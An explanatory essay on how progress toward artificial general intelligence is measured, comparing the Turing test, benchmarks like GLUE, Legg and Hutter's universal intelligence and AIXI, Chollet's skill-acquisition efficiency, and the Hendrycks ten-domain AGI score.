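# Measuring Progress Toward General Machine Intelligence, and the Role of Trial and Error in AI Research

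## What is being measured, and how progress is judged

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including tasks one has not prepared for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that has this ability at about human level or above. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. They say the field still has no clear framework for measuring how close machines have come to AGI.

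Without an agreed definition of AGI, whether a system qualifies depends on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tested the claim against several families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was supported under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on stages of capability, the methods of human intelligence testing, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result was inconclusive under economic definitions because there was not enough data on how much human work the systems had replaced. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the exercise is more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it.

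### Training and testing a neural network

Most of the systems now in dispute are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, or trillions in the largest cases. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and produces an answer, such as the probability that the photograph contains a cat. The parameters start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training means repeatedly giving the network examples, measuring how far its answers are from the right ones, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Researchers call this measure of error the training error, or loss.

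A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training lowers the average loss. The loss is about 0.69 when *p* is one half and about 2.3 when *p* is one tenth. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and people's preferences, which turns it into an assistant that follows requests.

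A low loss shows that the model predicts text well, but it does not show directly what else the model can do, and nobody can simply work that out by inspecting the parameters. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that theory seldom predicts how a network will behave, even though the network is fully specified in mathematics and code. AI researchers therefore largely use tests in place of theory, whereas most engineers use them to confirm what theory leads them to expect.

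As a basic precaution, researchers divide the examples into a training set, which the network learns from, and a test set, which they hold back for scoring. Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data, and it comes in degrees. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) contrasts a program that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs, after seeing many like them, with a robot that can make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The kitchen may be out of distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the training data rather than being just another example of the same kind. No dependable rule separates these two sorts of novelty, as Nguyen notes, so two people can accept the same test result and still disagree about how much generalisation it took.

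A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems from different teams. Benchmarks are prone to contamination, which occurs when test questions or close copies of them appear in a system's training data. A system trained on the answers may only be recalling them. Benchmarks are also prone to saturation, which occurs when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them.

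### Three tests that settled less than people expected

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, set aside the question of whether machines can think as too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. The game was attractive because the interrogator could bring up almost any subject, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

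Machines have passed that mark, though it took longer than fifty years. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat with a person and a language model at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, as the human in 73% of games, according to the university's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, so they were right in only 27%. Those games used a prompt that told the model to play a particular persona, and its performance dropped sharply without it. A persona prompt does not make a model better at arithmetic or chess, so the judges were in good part scoring the model's manner.

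The length of the game matters too. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that some models still passed when conversations ran to fifteen minutes, though by a narrower margin, and that another attempt at the three-player game had a contrasting result. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a public two-player version with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, in which people facing a bot identified it correctly 60% of the time. Chollet made the more basic objection that the test relies on judges to define intelligence when they have no definition themselves.

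Chess looked more objective. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell observed that it involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and many then expected that a machine would need all of these to play well. In the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might decline a game because it was bored. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It won largely by evaluating many positions quickly (200 million a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*), and it could do nothing but play chess. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written around the time of an earlier match that Kasparov won, noted that the program could not even answer the question "What is checkmate?"

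Chollet argues persuasively that skill at chess is good evidence of general intelligence in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that would also serve for many other things. A machine can play well without that ability, by using rules its engineers wrote or through vast amounts of practice. Others see this argument as merely moving the goalposts. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who, each time a computer managed something new, said that it was not thinking. A drawback of Chollet's argument is that, if it is right, no skill at any single task can ever demonstrate intelligence in a machine, unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

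To measure language ability broadly, researchers built GLUE, a 2018 benchmark that combined nine tests of English comprehension into one score. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE came to serve as a general marker of progress for the whole field of language processing. Models passed the estimated human score in about a year. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2; by early July 2019 the best system had 88.4, against an estimate of 87.1 for people without special training. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) judged GLUE no longer suitable and offered a harder successor with eight tasks. Yet on a separate set of diagnostic sentences that came with GLUE, models scored 0.42 where people scored 0.80, so models were still worse than people at understanding English when GLUE's main score could no longer measure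 the gap.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Its index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the variation expected from chance alone, and saturation counts as high when the gap is less than about six tenths of that variation. The figure of 29 should be treated with caution. To stop very large tests from dominating, the researchers treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which inflates the estimate of chance variation and makes a high saturation rating more likely. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same grade on the five-grade scale, although the ranking from least to most saturated changed little. The index can also be high when the leading models have similar scores well short of full marks.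 Even when those scores are near the top, the scores alone cannot show whether the models have mastered the task or the test is too coarse to detect the differences that remain.

### What "converging" can mean

People who say that AI methods are converging on general intelligence may mean that scores are rising on every test at once, that differently built systems end up with the same abilities, or that the list of things people can do and machines cannot is getting shorter. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

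In July 2019, the leading system on GLUE beat the human estimate for the benchmark as a whole, but on only four of its nine tasks. An average score can rise above the human estimate without improvement on most of the tasks. Scores can also rise because developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for each of them, an objection Chollet raised against GLUE and its successor. A rise across tests that nobody had prepared for would be much stronger evidence of progress.

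The list of tasks that machines cannot yet do can get shorter without any general rise in machine intelligence. Chess came off the list in 1997, but Deep Blue was no better at anything else. In principle, engineers could clear a long list by building a separate machine for each task, and still not have general intelligence. So it matters whether one system or many account for the removals. It also matters who wrote the list and when, because an item added after someone has seen where machines fail is a different sort of evidence from one that was already there.

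Two systems can share an ability without either having broad abilities. Deep Blue searched through chess positions using knowledge that its engineers had supplied, while AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed in 2017, learned by playing against itself. Both reached championship-level chess, but in 2019 Chollet knew of no application for AlphaZero outside board games. Language models are also harder to compare if they learned from much the same text. They may agree because of that text, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether different methods produce the same results.

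### How a test's faults pass into the methods

Turing expected the builders of thinking machines to proceed by trial and error. They would build a simple "child machine", teach it, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it was better or worse. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. Researchers now base much of this judgment on benchmark scores. They refine the techniques that raise scores, as Nguyen describes, and discard the ones that do not.

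Suppose a team wants a program that recognises cows and tests it on 1,000 photographs, half of them with a cow. Cows mostly stand in fields, so 475 of the 500 cow pictures show grass, while 475 of the other 500 do not. One variant of the program has learned the shape of the animal and gets 900 pictures right. Another answers "cow" whenever there is grass and gets 950 right. The team keeps the second and builds its next round of variants on it. Nobody has cheated, but the team has kept a program that cannot recognise a cow on a beach and discarded one that usually could.

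Nguyen cites a well-known study that found a milder form of this fault in real image classifiers, which recognised cows far more readily against grass than on a beach. Turing thought that an experimenter could outpace evolution by tracing the cause of a weakness and choosing the next change to address it. That works when the weakness is visible, but here the faulty program scores higher on the test, so the team has no reason to look for a fault. The team could find it by adding a couple of dozen photographs from a beach, but not by adding ten thousand more from the same fields.

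Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some want a mathematical definition of general intelligence that specifies what a perfect score would mean before anyone writes a test. Others, including Burnell and colleagues, would compare machines with a broad sample of adults, one mental faculty at a time. A third group sees no need to settle the definition first. They expect trial and error and added computing power, which have brought the field this far, to produce general intelligence. Sceptics answer that scores on tests of this kind can keep rising indefinitely without bringing general intelligence any closer.

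## The view that general intelligence can be defined mathematically

The best-known mathematical definition of intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed about seventy informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then replaced each part of that phrase with a mathematical object. The resulting definition gives any agent, whether a person, a fly or a program, a single number that depends only on its behavior.

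The definition is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to measure intelligence when discussing machines at and beyond human level. Because the score is continuous, the paper can treat AGI and superintelligence as regions of one scale without specifying exactly where either begins.

### From a phrase to a formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a maze. The environment produces an observation and a numerical reward, the agent chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far, and the cycle repeats. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they cannot assume that a machine will understand instructions. Just as a trainer gets a dog to do a trick by rewarding it, an environment's rule for giving rewards sets the agent's goal.

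One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up, keeps both coins if the guess is right and otherwise gets nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. With biased coins, it may be better to guess none or two. A capable agent would notice the bias after some rounds and change its guess.

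The agent's success in an environment, *V*, is the total reward it can expect there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that an endless game cannot produce an infinite score. A more common solution is to shrink rewards by a fixed percentage for each step of delay, but that limits how far ahead the agent benefits from planning. With a 5% reduction per step, the limit is about 20 steps, and some tasks need longer plans.

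Legg and Hutter take "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those with an element of chance. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. A formula with fourth powers also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong.

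To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a very low *K*, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A string of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a *K* of about a trillion, because nothing much shorter than the string itself will reproduce it. An environment's weight is 2^(−*K*), so each extra bit of complexity halves it. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then the weighted sum of its success in every environment μ:

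Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, so its score is 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.003, or 0.253. Agent B earns 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so its score is 0.228. B does far better in two of the three environments, but A scores higher because it does better in the simplest one, which has the most weight.

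By this measure Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue does badly in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter show that a program which keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations would rank above it. They are less sure where a person would rank. Because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, they allow that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. This follows from their decision to favour no species, though it will seem odd to anyone who thinks of human intelligence as the standard case.

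Legg and Hutter insist that only performance counts. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table, and many people feel that such a machine would not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that if a machine succeeds across a huge range of environments, they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a table.

### AIXI, and why nobody can run it

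Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score in 2000 and named it AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents it as a combination of two older ideas: Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its situation and giving each an initial probability of 2^(−*K*). After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the others. It then works through all possible futures to find the plan with the highest expected reward across all the environments, weighted by their probabilities. It takes the plan's first action and starts again.

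Neither AIXI's choices nor the scores can be computed, because *K* cannot. To find the *K* of a string, one would have to run every program shorter than the shortest one known to print it, and see whether any of them printed it too. Some would still be running after a year, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually stop and print the string. Any program that prints the string proves that *K* is no larger than that program's length, but no general method can prove that a shorter one doesn't exist. Even if all the values of *K* were known, AIXI's search through possible futures would take far too long to carry out.

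Legg and Hutter answer that a definition does not have to serve as a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern at all, and no finite set of checks can confirm that a sequence is random. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a particular list of checks, someone could build a patterned sequence that passes them all. The comparison applies well to benchmarks, since developers can prepare a system for any fixed list of tasks. But a definition is useful in practice only if some test can approximate it.

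Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and avoided calculating *K*. If a computer generates programs by choosing bits at random, each program of *n* bits appears with probability 2^(−*n*). Short programs therefore appear more often, in roughly the proportions the formula requires. Each program serves as an environment, and an agent's average reward over a large sample of these environments estimates its score.

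They wrote the environments in a minimal programming language with eight instructions, plus one they added to produce random symbols. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps per cycle. About 90% of programs finished in time. Rewards ran from −100 to 100, and the first bit of each program determined whether their sign was reversed, so an agent acting at random would average zero. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs in each test.

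When each run lasted 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in the order Legg and Veness expected. The random agent came last, then one that favoured whichever action had produced the highest average reward, then three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning method. MC-AIXI, a simplified version of AIXI that a computer can run, came first. It did less well in shorter runs, apparently because its more detailed model of the environment took longer to learn. The ranking is encouraging but weak evidence for the measure, because the researchers checked it only against their own opinion of which agents were more intelligent, and all the agents were small learning programs.

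Others have made the definition practical by changing it. The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the 1990s, uses letter series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), each with a calculated complexity. To make complexity computable, the C-test also counts a program's running time, but Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program took over two trillion program runs. They also object that someone taking the C-test only has to predict, never to explore. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) continues this approach with a new C-test referenced to language models. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. Anyone can compute that sum, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, which Legg and Hutter wanted to determine mathematically.

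### The choice of machine

Their formula also contains such a choice. The length of a program depends on its language or, in the theory's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Legg and Veness give the example of Lisp, a language designed for handling lists. On a reference machine that resembled Lisp, environments built from lists would have short programs and therefore large weights, so an agent that was good with lists would score well.

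Any of these machines can run another's programs if it has a translator, so switching machines changes *K* by at most the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter relied on this when they described their measure as nearly free of bias, although they admitted that the ranking of agents could change. Even a bounded change in *K* can matter, because each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight. The table shows agents A and B again and adds a second machine, on which the same three environments have complexities of 4, 2 and 3 bits.

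| | Bits on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Environment 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Environment 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Score on machine 1** | | | 0.253 | 0.228 |
| **Score on machine 2** | | | 0.119 | 0.294 |

B now wins easily. Neither agent has changed, and no complexity has moved by more than two bits.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this effect has no limit. In one possible environment, an agent gets full reward forever if its first action is the right one, and no reward otherwise. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, however well it does in other environments. Leike and Hutter extended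 this idea to show that any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, scores as close as one likes to the maximum on some machine. On other machines, AIXI itself scores close to zero.

AIXI can also perform badly if it uses a bad machine to form its initial beliefs. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that makes AIXI almost certain from the start that breaking some arbitrary rule even once will end all reward forever. AIXI could find out that this is false only by breaking the rule, which seems too dangerous, so it follows the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. When predicting a string of binary digits, it could keep getting only a third of them right, while random guessing would get half.

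Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a way to define which machines are natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring short translators does not help much either. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a bad machine that makes AIXI obey the rule whenever obeying is expected to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward needs at most seven extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives a condition that any class of well-behaved machines would have to meet, but leaves open whether such a class exists.

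*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AIXI does better if it sometimes explores instead of always taking the action that looks best. Exploring partly remedies AIXI's behaviour, but the measure's scores still depend on the machine. It is uncertain how much this dependence matters in practice. Legg and Veness got much the same results after changing several details of their machine, but the changes were small, and they said they needed to try other machines. At present the formula can rank agents only after somebody has decided which environments count as simple.

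*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the preference for simplicity altogether. It does not accept Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners are equal if every possible problem counts equally. David Wolpert proved a version for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one in 1997 for optimisation, which means searching for the best among many options. *Computational reach of machine learning models is independent of untrained quantum resources* (2023) summarises the second result as saying that no algorithm is better or worse than any other on average over all optimisation problems, weighted equally. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the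 continuum* (2014) restates this by saying that an algorithm that beats blind random search on some set of problems must do worse than blind search, on average, on the rest.

A row of four lamps shows why. A learner sees that the first three are on and has to guess the fourth. If all sixteen patterns of on and off are equally likely, two patterns fit what the learner has seen, and the fourth lamp is on in one and off in the other. The learner will therefore be right half the time, whether it expects patterns to continue or to break. More lamps would not help, because when every pattern is equally likely, the lamps already seen carry no information about the next one. The theorem for learning counts only unseen cases, as this example does. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that otherwise a learner's ability to reproduce its training data would distort the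 comparison.

No method can therefore be the best at every conceivable problem, so "general" cannot mean that. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that claim true generality. The theorem also came up in a public argument in December 2025, after Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, dismissed the idea of general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the theorem constrains any practical, finite system but still described brains as extremely general.

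The no free lunch theorems don't rule out a method that does well on the problems that actually occur, provided that these have something in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems do. Data drawn at random from all the possibilities almost never has a short description. The chance that a program can shorten a random string by 20 bits or more is below one in 500,000. They used trained neural networks as compressors to show that real data is much more compressible.

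Suppose 10,000 photographs each belong to one of ten categories. Recording each photograph's category takes about 3.3 bits, or 33,000 bits in all. If a network gives the right category a probability of 0.9 every time, recording the categories with its help takes only 0.15 bits each, or 1,500 bits in all. The description of the network must also be counted. If it takes fewer than about 31,000 bits, the net saving is at least roughly 500 bits, which would be practically impossible if the categories were random. Goldblum and colleagues found savings of this kind on standard image collections and on most of the tables of data they tested.

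They also rearranged tables about subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned to make useful predictions, although these images had no spatial structure. This is good evidence against the common inference that every type of problem needs its own type of learner. People had collected all this data because they expected to find patterns in it, so it is not a fair sample of everything in the universe. But it is the sort of data that AI systems deal with.

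The finding gives Legg and Hutter some support, since their weights would lead one to expect simple structure, but many other ways of favouring simple problems would fit the same data. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define a system's generality as its expected performance over a stated distribution of tasks, without committing to any particular way of favouring simple problems. They see no need to suppose that a hidden quantity called intelligence produces the performance. Because a system that fails only on the easiest tasks can have the same average as one that fails only on the hardest, they would also report how success falls as difficulty rises. Their proposal avoids uncomputable quantities, but whoever runs the evaluation still has to decide which tasks are representative.

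### Chollet's definition: how efficiently a system learns

Chollet concludes from the no-free-lunch theorems that intelligence has no absolute scale. Every learner, including a person, relies on assumptions that suit some problems and not others. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when psychologists asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. Chollet compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can do many things that human bodies did not evolve to do, such as climbing Everest or playing basketball, but would not survive long on Venus. Anyone measuring intelligence therefore has to specify the range of tasks, and Chollet thinks the sensible range is the one that people can handle.

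Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about whether performance is the right thing to measure. As with chess, a developer can raise a system's skill at other tasks by adding built-in knowledge or data. Given enough recorded play, a program could master any video game by finding the recorded situation closest to the current one and copying the response. More recordings would make it better at that game but no better at learning anything else. So Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience.

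In symbols, a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is:

*I* = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

The average covers a chosen set of tasks. For each task, θ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. Chollet calls both choices subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, an evaluator would give no value to tasks unrelated to human life.

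A curriculum, *C*, is one complete course of training, consisting of the situations the system met, its responses and the feedback it received. Pr(*C*) is the probability of that course. The sum includes only courses after which the system reaches the required skill, so a system that succeeds half the time loses about half its score.

**Generalisation difficulty** (*GD*) depends on the shortest program that solves the task and the shortest that would have done perfectly in training. It is the number of extra bits needed to produce the first program, given the second and the system as it was before training, divided by the length of the first. (Chollet's verbal definition calls this the fraction "explained", but the formula gives the fraction left over.) If the shortest solution is 100 bits long, and producing it from the second program and the untrained system takes another 50 bits, *GD*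 is 0.5. If the simplest rule that fits the training cases also solves the test cases, *GD* is zero.

**Priors.** *P* is the fraction of the solution that the system contained before training. If 10 of the solution's 100 bits were already there, *P* is 0.1. Built-in knowledge irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to *P*.

**Experience** (*E*) is the sum of the information about the solution that was available to the system at each step of training, also as a fraction of the solution's length. Information counts only if it is relevant and the system has not yet absorbed it. If a fast learner has understood a game after ten rounds, Chollet does not count the next ninety. If a slow learner needs all hundred, he counts them all, even when they repeat earlier information.

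Suppose two systems reach the same skill at this 100-bit task. Both start with 10 bits of the solution and always succeed, the task has a difficulty of 0.5 for each, and ω × θ is 1. The first system learns from 40 bits of useful information, so its *E* is 0.4 and its score is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The second needs to see the same information six times to learn it, so its *E* is 2.4 and its score is 0.5 / (0.1 + 2.4), or 0.2. The two would get the same result on a test of skill, but by Chollet's measure the first is five times as intelligent. A third system with the whole solution built in would score zero, because it would have nothing left to generalise.

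In Chollet's formula, continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 has a generalisation difficulty of zero and adds nothing to the score, because the simplest rule that fits the numbers also gives the next one. Legg and Hutter treat the same question as a model case of intelligence. Chollet admits that his approach may seem to go against Occam's razor, but answers that intelligence involves being ready for situations that differ from the past, for which the simplest summary of the past is often inadequate. This is reasonable for many practical tasks but harder to accept for science, where finding a simple law that continues to hold seems to take considerable intelligence.

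A more common objection is that efficient learning is only part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that it is one way intelligence shows itself, but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which measures learning against the energy it uses, warns that a system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency by its own measure but not zero intelligence. A similar worry arises about Chollet's measure, under which a fully trained program is only a product of intelligence and has none itself. Legg and Hutter had noticed that everyday ideas of intelligence divide in the same way over children, who learn fast but know little. Chollet does not claim to have found the one true definition, only one that would steer research towards flexible systems.

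Both definitions give a lower score to an agent that learns slowly. Under universal intelligence, this is because the agent misses rewards while it is learning. Neither formula counts computing power. Legg and Hutter argue that it should not matter. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, would not be more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Chollet leaves open the possibility of adding computing and energy use to his definition. The main difference is that Chollet's definition also takes into account what a system knew at the start. If a language model has read thousands of worked puzzles before it sees a new one, that reading counts as prior knowledge and lowers the model's score if it is relevant to the new puzzle.

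*GD*, *P* and *E* all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so they are uncomputable for the same reason as universal intelligence, and they also depend on the choice of reference machine. No general method can find the shortest solution to a task. Calculating Pr(*C*) would require knowing the probability of every course of training that might have led to success. The evaluator chooses the remaining terms, θ and ω.

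Chollet therefore tried to control these terms rather than calculate them. A test can hold priors roughly equal by requiring only knowledge that people have from infancy, such as the idea that objects persist, and by listing that knowledge openly. It can limit experience by giving only a few examples of each task, and keep generalisation difficulty high by using tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. If two systems then reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, in this way.

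The test no longer requires the formula, but its results depend on how well the puzzles represent the wider range of human tasks. Aguilera Briones objects that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. One of Chollet's own requirements for a good benchmark would test this objection, since the designers should show statistically that systems that succeed on it also succeed at a range of real tasks.

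## The view that machines should be compared with human abilities

Legg and Hutter's definition requires choosing a reference machine, and Chollet's requires choosing a range of tasks. Many researchers would base the choice on people, the only agreed example of general intelligence. They list human abilities and test a machine on each one. A machine that matches people on the whole list then counts as AGI, however it works inside. Psychologists have been designing tests of human abilities for more than a century, so researchers have many tests to start from.

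In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which resembles the standard levels of driving automation. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the definitions of the scale's two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it can do to a given standard.

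Performance runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain the higher levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system at the 90th and a "virtuoso" system at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a narrow system at the virtuoso level. The leading systems of about 2024 were general but had reached only the emerging level.

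The scale gives generality only two values, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel thought this too crude and proposed five levels of breadth instead. A more practical difficulty is that the original scale came without tests, so it could not be used to measure how far a particular system still had to go.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its detailed list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many tests to many people and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. The theory has three layers: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing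 in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the definition to a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-wrote the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and made ten domains from the rest. Each is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

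| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
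| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this deficit to amnesia and think it may be the biggest obstacle to AGI. Other strengths can hide the deficit. For example, a programmer can paste an entire project into a model's context window (the text it can take in at once), which makes the model appear to have the project in long-term memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks.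 GPT-5 also scored zero out of four points for avoiding invented facts and two out of four for working out a rule from examples.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and have graders use the best tests available at the time to judge whether a system can do them. This makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the exact questions, but two graders could reach different totals. GPT-5's total of 57% is its share of full marks, which represent mastery of all ten domains. It does not mean that GPT-5 outperformed 57% of adults, and even a college-educated adult might not get full marks.

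The total also depends on how the researchers divide up the abilities. McGrew's list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while the definition treats them as two domains, so together they make up a fifth of the score. If they counted as one domain, GPT-5 would score 61%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but keeps only five domains and gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, so a program with no sensorimotor ability could score at most 50%. Aguilera Briones makes the more general point that the theory specifies the abilities but not how to weight them or how to adapt human tests for machines.

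In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model* still used the original figures in November. The published scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but some of the most striking progress since then would not raise them. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on the top tier of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on the Hendrycks scale, so Astra could not get a higher mathematics score.

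In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that ordinary research and engineering can close most of the remaining gaps. They report that Khoja, who co-authored the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

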